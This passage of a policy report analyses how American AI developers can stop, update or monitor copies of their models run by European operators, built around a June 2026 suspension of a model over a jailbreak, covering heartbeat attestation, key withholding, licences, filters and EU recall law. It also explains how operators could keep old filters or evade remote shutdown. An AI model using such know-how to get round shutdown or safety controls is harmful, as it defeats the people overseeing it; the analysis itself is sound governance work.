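The law can also require a developer to do something it is unable to do. If the June 2026 order had covered a copy in a locked room in Frankfurt, Anthropic could have stopped supplying updates and asked the ministry to switch the copy off, but it could not have forced the ministry to agree.

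Developers limit their own right to retire a hosted model by promising notice. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how programmers cope with retirements, reports that OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. These promises concern planned retirements and do not protect against an emergency stop. Fable 5 became unavailable on the evening the order arrived.

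### Ways to stop a copy

Revoking accounts is the simplest way for a foreign developer to cut off access to a model. It works when every request passes through a system run by the developer or by a cloud company willing to act for it. A European operator that issues its own accounts can refuse to revoke them, and revoking accounts does not remove the weights from its machines.

A developer that delivers its weights encrypted can later withhold the key, unless the key is already on the operator's site. Without the key, a running copy keeps running but cannot restart after a fault. The operator could avoid restarting for a while, although some security fixes require it.

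*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, a VentureBeat article, describes a version sold by Cirrascale, an American cloud company. The server keeps Gemini's weights in memory rather than on a disk, so the model is erased when the server loses power. This protects Google against theft. It would also help Google stop a copy if the customer needed Google's help to reload the model after a power cut, but a ministry would presumably insist on being able to reload it alone.

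Researchers have also tried building the lock into the weights, so that the model works properly only for someone with an access key, even on unprotected hardware. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) reports that earlier locks often failed when a customer trained the model further for a new purpose, because that training could give people without the key full use of the model. The paper proposes a lock meant to survive such training. This is still a research method, and the commercial designs described here rely on protected hardware.

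Google probably has the most explicit stop mechanism in a published product. In the connected version of Google Distributed Cloud, Gemini runs on a certified server in the customer's building. The server must continually prove to Google, over the internet, that it is running approved software, a process called remote attestation. Google Cloud warns customers that if this "heartbeat" fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model will shut down until the heartbeat returns.

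An operator cannot defeat this mechanism by unplugging the network cable, because that causes the shutdown. Google presents the heartbeat as a security check, not as a way to recall models. But Google could presumably stop a copy by rejecting its heartbeat, and an American order could require Google to do so. A long internet outage would also stop the copy.

A foreign developer can use an expiring licence to stop software that has no network connection. The software checks the date and stops running when the licence expires unless somebody has installed a new one. But if a ministry renews for a year in January and the developer discovers a flaw in February, the developer has to wait eleven months to stop the software this way. An operator can negotiate a licence long enough to outlast most disputes, and with a permanent licence the developer can't use this method at all.

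Other parts of a disconnected system also have expiry dates. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped appliance 1.0.6 release notes* (2026) announce a way to renew the certificates that virtual machines use to check their start-up software. A disconnected customer may therefore occasionally need something new from its supplier, though an expired certificate does not necessarily stop a machine and Google does not present this as a form of control.

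### Ways to change a copy

The quickest way to repair a safeguard is often to change a filter outside the model, as Anthropic did in June. Its filters are smaller AI systems that check users' requests to Fable 5 and the model's answers. Requests that the new filter blocks now go to an older model, Opus 4.8. An installation in the ministry's building would need a second model on site to handle blocked requests this way. Otherwise, users would get a refusal.

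Separate filters are also easier to undo. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) explains that an engineer can swap or remove an add-on module without changing the underlying model. Undoing a change inside the model's layers means restoring the complete earlier version. An operator may therefore accept a new filter more readily than new weights, since the operator can undo the change the same day if the filter blocks too much ordinary work.

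An operator that controls the surrounding software can also keep the old filter or switch filtering off. If the filter is part of the approved software, attestation can prevent the operator from switching it off, because a machine without the filter would fail the check. Attestation does less to prevent the operator from keeping the old filter. In an air-gapped room, a device that releases the key on site would keep releasing it to machines with the old filter, because the developer cannot reach the device to withdraw approval.

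Some faults are in the model itself, and the developer can fix them only by replacing the weights. This needs the most cooperation, because somebody must deliver a very large file and a careful operator will test the new model on its own tasks before trusting it.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a way to make such updates easier to check. The developer sends a limited change to a fixed starting version, and the recipient can verify mechanically that the new weights stay within the agreed limits and can restore the old version exactly. The paper tested the method on models with 1.7 billion and 27 billion weights. An operator like S3NS could use it to confirm that nobody had replaced the whole model, but could not tell from the size of the weight changes how the updated model would behave.

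### Which powers survive in each arrangement

In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first leading closed model that customers would be able to run on their own premises. Anthropic and OpenAI did not then offer this for their latest models. On 2 December 2026, Amazon announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres through its AI Factories product. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) reports that the offer includes Fable models, and GIGAZINE's *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are also available this way.

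In the product Amazon calls "on-premises", the customer supplies only the space and electricity. Amazon installs and operates the machines, according to its *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). GIGAZINE describes an Anthropic diagram in which the model and its automated safety checks run in the customer's data centre, while management and software updates come through an outside Amazon region. A ministry that bought this product would keep its prompts in its own building, but an American company would still run the model.

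The table therefore separates connected systems at a customer's site from air-gapped ones. It covers American developers with customers in Europe.

| Arrangement | Stop | Update | Observe use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access in the US | Alone, within hours | Alone, once a fix is ready | Yes, within its privacy promises | Stop: Anthropic on June 2026. Update: *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Observe: inferred from Anthropic's analysis of misuse patterns |
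| American-run European region | Through the cloud company, within hours | Through the cloud company, perhaps within days | Little or nothing | Stop: LBC on June 2026. Update: inferred from Anthropic's reliance on cloud partners. Observe: Amazon |
| European-run cloud with American software | Only if the operator agrees | The developer offers a fix and the operator decides | Only what the operator reports | Update: Thales. Stop and observe: inferred from the operator's control of accounts and data |
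| Connected system at the customer's site | Through the supplier, in about half an hour in Google's design | Through the supplier | Probably whether the system is running, but not prompts | Stop: inferred from Google Cloud. Update: Sambi and GIGAZINE. Observe: Amazon on prompts, otherwise inferred |
| Air-gapped installation | None, unless a licence expires | The customer decides whether to carry in a fix | None | Update: Google Cloud. Stop and observe: inferred from the lack of a connection |
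| Freely downloadable weights | None | The developer can publish a fix, but users can ignore it | None, unless users report back | Stop and update: *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Observe: inferred from users running their own copies |

The first row is the simplest case, but even there the developer often rents its machines. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting model weights from theft, notes that a developer who rents keeps control of the software but gives up physical control of the hardware. The developer can stop its own model without asking the cloud company.

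In the second row, the developer needs the cloud company's cooperation. Amazon cooperated in June, but its European Sovereign Cloud, which only staff in the EU operate, may be a harder case. Isik (2026), Amazon's chief technologist for sovereign cloud, writes in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* that authorised members of that staff can use a copy of the source code, and that the cloud could run "indefinitely" if cut off. A recall would therefore require Amazon employees in Europe to act. They would probably act on a safety warning from a developer, since their employer sells that developer's model.

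The question may not arise often in Amazon's sovereign cloud in Brandenburg. Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud* reports that Amazon planned to add its own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon can stop serving an open-weight model there, but OpenAI could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

The connected row covers two products, one from Google and one from Amazon. The customer owns the server that runs Google's product, and *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) says Google manages the software throughout its life. For its own product, Amazon also provides and runs the machines. Amazon has not published a heartbeat rule like Google's, so the half-hour figure applies only to Google. In both cases, the company delivering updates could presumably install a new filter soon after the developer finished it.

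The source for the air-gapped row is Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which tells customers to download the software on a connected machine and carry it in on a portable drive.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) provides evidence for the last row. Websites can remove an open model's files, which hinders casual misusers, but nobody can recall every copy. The report contrasts this with closed models, whose hosts can give every user a fix at once.

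A developer loses the ability to observe a copy of its model sooner than the ability to stop or update it, even without a government order or a new law. Amazon says model providers have no access to customers' content when the model runs in AI Factories. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises Gemini on customers' own servers under a single licence "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". Much of this design addresses the older worry about surveillance, and customers have good reasons to want it. But a developer that can still stop or update such a copy may not know that it needs to.

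Google's on-premises product gives the customer audit logs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so a ministry using it could check for prompts that suggest misuse itself. It would need to know what new jailbreaks look like, and the developer would be the obvious source of that information.

### A newly found jailbreak, copy by copy

Suppose researchers tell an American developer on a Monday morning about a new way round its model's safeguards that gets the model to write working attack code. The developer decides to suspend the model and train a new filter. Training the filter takes 18 days, the time between the June order and its withdrawal. This is a reasonable assumption because Anthropic had its new filter by then, but an easier repair could be much faster. The other times below are also estimates.

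By Monday evening the developer has stopped the copies it hosts in the United States. Copies in Amazon's Frankfurt region stop the same evening if Amazon acts as quickly as it did in June. If the developer were Google, and were willing to use the heartbeat this way, it could stop a connected server in a customer's building by refusing the server's heartbeat for about half an hour.

If a foreign developer phoned a European operator with a warning and asked it to shut down a model, the operator's engineers could do so within an hour. But they might want evidence first, because acting on a false alarm would interrupt a public service. They might also suspect that the US government was behind the request. If the warning was clear and came with a demonstration, a cautious operator would probably stop or restrict the model within a day or two.

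When a ministry runs a model on an air-gapped machine, a foreign developer that finds a flaw has to notify the ministry separately, perhaps by email. Once the right person has read the message, staff can switch off the machine. This could happen right away or a week later, and the developer cannot check whether it has happened at all. People who downloaded the weights may read about the flaw in the news, and some of them will welcome the flaw.

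The filter is ready on day 18, and the developer installs it on its own machines that day and restarts the model. Cloud partners may follow a few days later. When the June order ended, Anthropic set a date for restoring access through its own services, but promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft only "as quickly as possible".

The European operator quarantines the filter and tests whether it blocks the jailbreak without blocking too much else. A few days seems plausible for a small, urgent change, so the copy might be fixed between days 20 and 25.

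Downloading the files and copying them to the air-gapped system takes a day at most. Google supplies a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, so the ministry can confirm that the file arrived undamaged. Testing the filter and finding a time to install it could take several weeks. If the ministry updates only every three months, the fix might arrive after day 90. A downloaded copy gets the fix only if its user installs it, and some users will never do so.

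Stopping an air-gapped copy therefore doesn't have to take much longer than stopping a hosted one, if the ministry is willing to cooperate. An update takes longer even with full cooperation.

### What the sovereignty rules change

CADA's level 1 would not change the stop and update mechanisms. An American company could still revoke accounts, withhold keys and install new filters. Even at this level, the company would find it harder to observe use, because customers' data must normally stay in the EU. To look for misuse, it would need permission or a monitoring system in Europe.

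From level 2 upwards, the ban on remote features would probably cover both a heartbeat like Google's and a daily recall check. Blocking the heartbeat signal would shut down the model, so in practice Google would have to supply a version without the heartbeat. SecNumCloud would have much the same effect on a cloud service, since under its rules a foreign supplier must not be able to interfere with the operator's autonomy.

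Withholding a key from abroad looks equally difficult. The European Commission's draft includes "cryptographic materials" needed to provide the service among the provider's assets, which must be in the EU from level 2. If that covers the key to a model's weights, a key server in California would fail the audit. Moving the server to Frankfurt would satisfy the location rule, but the ban on remote features might still prevent the developer from controlling it.

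Filters and new weights would be delayed while the operator inspected them, but not prohibited. The list of evidence for auditors could cause more trouble, because it includes deployment records showing that "build, test and release locations are in the EU". This probably refers to the operator's own process for putting AI systems into service, but if an auditor applied it to the filter itself, a filter built in San Francisco might not pass.

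The developer's ability to observe how its model is used would shrink the most, because from level 2 upwards the service's data may not leave the EU. The draft also asks auditors to look for contract clauses that let the provider process data only to deliver the service, not to improve models. On a strict reading, even a European operator could not use the ministry's prompts to train a better filter inside the EU. The operator might be able to warn the developer in general terms that somebody had found a jailbreak, but the draft does not make clear whether such a warning counts as data from the service.

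Expiring licences would fit European sovereignty rules better than the other ways to stop a model. An expiry date takes effect without a command from abroad, so it does not look like a remote feature. SecNumCloud requires providers to keep their licences valid, which assumes that licences can expire. At level 4, however, a foreign company must not be able to materially influence a software component's "long-term continuity". If model weights count as software, a licence that the developer could refuse to renew would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

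These limits apply to cloud services and may not cover a system in the ministry's own building. If they don't, Google could keep its half-hour stop over a server there, but would have to give up the same power over a level 2 cloud service. The exemption is uncertain because Google manages the server's software, and a regulator might decide that this makes it a cloud service. Amazon's AI Factories look even more like cloud services, since Amazon operates the machines.

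Neither set of rules prevents an operator from promising to help. The ministry's contract could require the operator to act on a safety warning within 24 hours and install an approved filter within a week. The operator's staff would do both, so the developer would need no remote feature. But if the developer couldn't observe the system, it would have to take the operator's word that the work had been done.

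## Whether losing developer control makes AI less safe

One safety argument against sovereign deployments is that they take away the developer's means of detecting and correcting flaws. People keep finding serious flaws in AI models after release, and the developer is usually best placed to find and fix them. A contract can oblige the operator in Frankfurt to act on a developer's warning, but the developer then depends on the operator to do what it could once do alone. Flawed copies therefore run for longer, and the people they harm may have had no say in the arrangement. For example, if somebody got the ministry's model to write attack code, the victim might be a hospital in Spain.

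### Flaws appear after release

The claim about late discoveries has good support. Anthropic, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Anthropic still suspected, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic thought somebody probably would eventually.

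European guidance makes the same assumption. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that follow it must keep monitoring a model after release and give independent evaluators access to it. They normally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. An operator that installs fixes once a quarter could therefore still be running a flawed model after the flaw has been made public.

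How much a jailbreak matters depends on who can use that copy of the model. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. If a ministry runs its copy in a locked room, only staff can type prompts into it, so an attacker would need an insider or a document with hidden instructions that someone loads without noticing. The same flaw is much less dangerous there, even if it takes three months to fix. A European cloud operator that sells the model to thousands of businesses can't justify the same delay, because far more people could exploit the flaw.

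### Who finds the flaw

Anthropic tried to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 narrow or hard to develop, and relied on monitoring to catch any that worked. To do this it kept customers' data for 30 days, which it admitted had "real costs for us with customers". A European ministry has reason to object, since an American warrant could force Anthropic to hand over up to a month of its prompts. But if the ministry withholds its prompts, it also removes a protection Anthropic counted on when it judged the model safe to release.

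The developer also sees more than any one customer does. If an attacker tries a new jailbreak through forty accounts at forty companies, only the developer is likely to notice the pattern.

Yet Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak behind the June 2026 order. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. According to Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, says Anthropic refused to patch the flaw. Anthropic says it received only a verbal account of a narrow problem. Krikorian points out that nothing public shows who is right. Developer control helps only when the developer agrees that something needs fixing, and if Sacks is right, Anthropic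 had control of every copy and chose not to use it.

A developer that can't see the prompts can still monitor its model in other ways. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives eleven examples of monitoring after release, and most of them, such as bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and watching public forums for signs of misuse, need no connection to the customer's copy. But they do need somebody at the ministry who knows where to report a problem. The code also calls for the developer to provide an analysis of the cause after a serious incident, including the prompts involved. If only the ministry has a record of those prompts, the developer needs its help to complete the analysis.

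The European Commission can also look for flaws. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's weights and the machines that host the model, up to the level of access the developer's own staff have. That could make European officials less dependent on what a developer chooses to tell them. But evaluations are occasional and will not catch an attack in progress.

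### What developers' restrictions have reached

Developers restricted several models in 2026, but mostly before general release. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group, and OpenAI agreed to a limited first release of GPT-5.6. These measures limit who gets a model but don't affect copies already in use. Neither does a pause in training, which affects only later models.

Anthropic's new filter of June 2026 changed a model that people were already using. It reached every user of Fable 5 because the model ran on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. These restrictions therefore did not show whether a developer could fix or stop a copy held by an independent operator. The claim that sovereign deployments block such measures is inferred from how the products work. No sovereign copy is known to have done serious harm because its developer could not reach it, but this is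 weak reassurance because so few leading closed models have been installed this way.

The argument also applies mainly to closed models, since a developer gives up control of an open one when it publishes the weights. If the ministry runs Google's Gemma on a disconnected machine, it adds little danger, because an attacker can download Gemma too. For a similar reason, the code of practice exempts a developer from protecting a model's weights against theft if a more capable model is freely available. An independent operator with a copy of the best closed model adds more risk, since a theft or an unrepaired safeguard could give attackers something they cannot get elsewhere.

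### Whether the operator's own switch is enough

The operator can still turn off its own machines, even in an air-gapped room. This takes minutes once somebody has decided to do it.

The hard part is deciding to stop the model. Staff might notice by themselves that it keeps rejecting benefit claims from one district. They are less likely to recognise that an apparently ordinary request to repair some code is a jailbreak, so somebody has to tell them. The warning must reach someone who can understand it and has the authority to interrupt a public service, possibly outside working hours. The service also needs a way to run without the model, or that person will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

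An operator's ability to switch off a model is a better safeguard against errors than against misuse, because the operator has more reason to act on errors. A ministry whose model gives wrong answers suffers from the fault and will want it fixed. If the fault mainly helps somebody attack other people's networks, switching the model off interrupts the ministry's own work and mostly benefits others.

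Drills would show both sides how well it works before a real emergency. StandICT.eu's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems*, a discussion on a technical standards forum, recommends regular training and simulated recalls. The developer could send the ministry a test warning without notice, time how long the model takes to stop, and see whether staff can still do their work. The test would also reveal problems such as a warning left unread for a week.

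### A familiar version against a remote fix

A ministry may also be safer with a version it has tested than with one that a foreign company can change overnight. Updates can make a model less useful, as Anthropic's new filter did when it blocked more harmless programming requests. Under the code of practice, a developer that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine the safety justification it gave the EU's AI Office must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change.

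This reply holds only if the ministry has tested the model on its own work and the danger comes mostly from unexpected changes in behaviour. A frozen model's weights stay the same, but attackers keep learning how to get round its safeguards, so a version that was reasonably safe in March may be easy to misuse by September. Freezing makes more sense for a model that sorts internal files than for one that answers questions from the public.

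The update channel is a possible route for an attack, because whoever controls it can weaken a filter or replace a model for every connected customer. Just Security mentions reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models. Being able to use a model is very different from being able to alter it, but these reports are a reason not to assume that a developer's systems are impenetrable.

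Governments can use the channel too. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), an article from the American think tank AEI, quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that Anthropic agreed "to inform the U.S. government of any malicious activity". A European ministry could reasonably ask who decides what is malicious, and whether the monitoring that protects it from hackers might also be used to report on its own staff.

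The United States has the same worry about its own suppliers. A June 2026 national security memorandum, NSPM-11, calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify AI systems that US personnel depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Hendrix notes that a week later Washington made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum seeks to stop suppliers doing to the United States. The memorandum weakens the claim that European demands for control are merely protectionist. It still allows updates the government has approved, much as S3NS accepts Google's updates after inspecting them. Such inspection can protect against hostile updates while keeping most of the safety benefit of updating, provided the inspectors are skilled and quick enough.

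### Who should judge the harm

The last reply is that local authorities may judge local harm better than a foreign developer. If a model treats some benefit claimants unfairly, a German regulator, who knows the law, can interview the people affected and weigh the damage against the disruption of closing the service, whereas an engineer in California can do little of this.

The reply is weaker when the harm crosses borders, as with attack code, but stopping a model can still do local harm that a distant government may overlook. Hendrix writes that close allies were already relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems when the June order arrived. With early access to Mythos Preview, the team behind the Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs for a single release, according to Krikorian. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those flaws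 had been patched. Krikorian concedes that most of them gave attackers no working way in. Still, a European cybersecurity agency would want to consider the repairs that would stop as well as the attacks that might be prevented.

A regulator can make that judgement only if it has technical staff and evidence about the flaw. It would often have to get that evidence from the developer, so excluding the developer completely would make local judgement worse.

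Concentrated control also has political drawbacks. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that limiting access to such models gives a few companies more power and makes the industry less transparent and less competitive. This objection concerns who holds the power, so it would apply even if the companies used it well.

### The June order as a safety recall

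The June 2026 order is the hard case because two descriptions of it are plausible. American officials defended it as a response to a model that people could misuse, while in Europe it looked like the cutoff that politicians had warned about. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, wrote that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Anthropic described the order as "recalling a commercial model".

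Lutnick's letter was poorly targeted as a recall. A manufacturer that finds a brake fault recalls the car from every driver, but the letter restricted only foreigners, although an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Other models also had similar abilities. Krikorian cites a British government test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. He accepts that this does not prove other models are equal to Mythos.

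However, a government does not have to wait for an attack before acting on a serious flaw, and Krikorian is inclined to believe the people who saw the security briefings. The suspension also gave Anthropic time to build a better filter. But the government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security points out, and Krikorian says it told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while the order was carried out. Outsiders, including those in Europe, therefore can't check the reasoning or easily tell a justified recall from a political punishment.

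An operator that runs a model on its own machines can ignore a shutdown order, whether or not the order is justified. If the ministry had been running Fable 5 this way, the model would have stayed on. If the American government was right about the danger, one more risky copy would have remained in use, though probably with few users. If the government was wrong, the ministry would have avoided a needless interruption.

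### Could a rule allow recalls and forbid cutoffs?

A rule that permitted shutdowns "for safety" and banned them for political reasons would not work. Every model has flaws, so a government that wanted to pressure Germany could always find one to cite. A workable rule would have to depend on conditions that others can check.

Krikorian suggests a stated threshold for action, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. Anthropic has similarly said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

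Suppose the United States and the EU agreed that a safety recall must apply to all users of a model version, whatever their nationality. The government requesting the recall would have to show the flaw to European experts, and the recall would end once a fix passed an agreed test. The June letter would not have qualified, because it singled out foreigners. A request to suspend Fable 5 for everybody might have qualified if the flaw had been demonstrated to the German and French cybersecurity agencies. Those agencies could then have told European operators to stop running their copies.

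The process would be slow for a real emergency, and every extra person who sees a working jailbreak could leak it. The agreement could therefore let operators stop a model for, say, three days in response to a warning, and then restart it unless a European authority had confirmed the danger. A false alarm would then interrupt service for three days. A government could still abuse the procedure, but it would have to do so repeatedly and in public.

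A good rule could separate recalls from cutoffs fairly well when a European operator holds the weights, because the US government would need the operator's cooperation, and the operator could ask to see the evidence first. The rule would hardly work when the ministry uses hosted access, because the American company controls that access and a US order would bind the company whatever the agreement said, unless Congress changed the law.

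American law currently offers little help. Just Security suggests that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue private, one-off directives. Some officials have wanted such rules, including Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser. According to an article on Lawfare, he called for developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies must for new medicines. Testing before release would reduce the need for recalls but might not eliminate it, since Fable 5 had also been tested extensively.

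### The EU's own power to recall a model

EU law already lets a public authority seek the recall of an American model. *Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider (normally the model's developer) restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

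The procedure gives developers more protection than Anthropic had in June. The EU's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can accept binding commitments instead of taking further action. According to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, providers should have the procedural rights found in EU product-safety enforcement. These protections are limited, though. The dialogue is optional. The Commission can ask for risk-reduction measures only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but the clause on recalls has no such condition. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market on an initial finding that its provider has broken the Act. An American developer could also worry about political misuse of these powers.

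Other duties apply to AI systems, meaning finished tools, when the Act classes their use as high-risk, such as helping to decide who receives public benefits. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think such a tool breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the organisations using it. If a German software company built the tool around an American model, the German company would normally be the provider.

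The ministry has duties as a "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let the people overseeing them intervene or shut them down. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the ministry has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Together, these articles require nearly everything the operator's switch needs to work.

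The Article 26 duties don't apply yet, and they will leave gaps when they do. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 for tools such as the benefits example and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A ministry that uses the same American model only to draft letters would probably not be using a high-risk system, so it would have no duty under Article 26 to watch for faults or to stop using the model if it found one. Police forces don't have to pass on sensitive operational data, so a developer might not learn about failures in some of the most serious uses.

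Article 93 directs a recall request to the developer, but the person who can carry it out may be an operator in Frankfurt who has no duty to do so. CADA would make this problem worse from level 2 upwards if operators had to block the remote function that a developer could use to comply. The European Commission says in its memorandum on the CADA proposal that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty" and that the new law reinforces the Act's main aims. The two laws don't strictly contradict each other, since an operator can switch off a model by hand, but the developer could face a request that it could not fulfil alone.

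### How to recall a copy out of reach

Under the Act's definitions, a developer might be able to recall a model even if some copies remain in use. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, its removal from service or its disabling. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as a measure to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both definitions concern systems, but Article 93 uses the same words for models. If the Commission interprets them the same way there, a developer could withdraw a model by ending new deliveries. It could recall the copies already delivered by warning every operator, ending their licences and asking them to delete the weights. This would count as a recall even if an operator refused.

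If the measures the Commission requested prove ineffective, the implementing regulation lets it reopen proceedings that could lead to a fine. It is unclear whether the Commission would punish a developer because a German ministry ignored a warning.

There seems to be no official guidance on how to carry out a recall. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists recall among the steps a developer should take when a model's risks become unacceptable, but doesn't explain how to do it. The implementing regulation covers evaluations and fines. The most relevant instruction is the code's more general requirement that safeguards take account of how a developer distributes its model, which suggests that developers should plan for a recall before they distribute the weights.

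The developer of a closed model could require a recall clause, because it would know each operator and could refuse to deliver the weights without one. The clause could name a contact the developer can reach at any hour, set a deadline for stopping the model, and require a test once or twice a year. To guard against pressure from Washington, it could let the operator restart the model unless the AI Office or a national authority confirmed the danger.

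It would still be difficult to prove that an operator had deleted the weights, because it could certify the deletion and keep a copy. The Commission's power to demand access under the implementing regulation applies to the model's provider, and an American developer cannot provide access to servers that an operator controls in Frankfurt.
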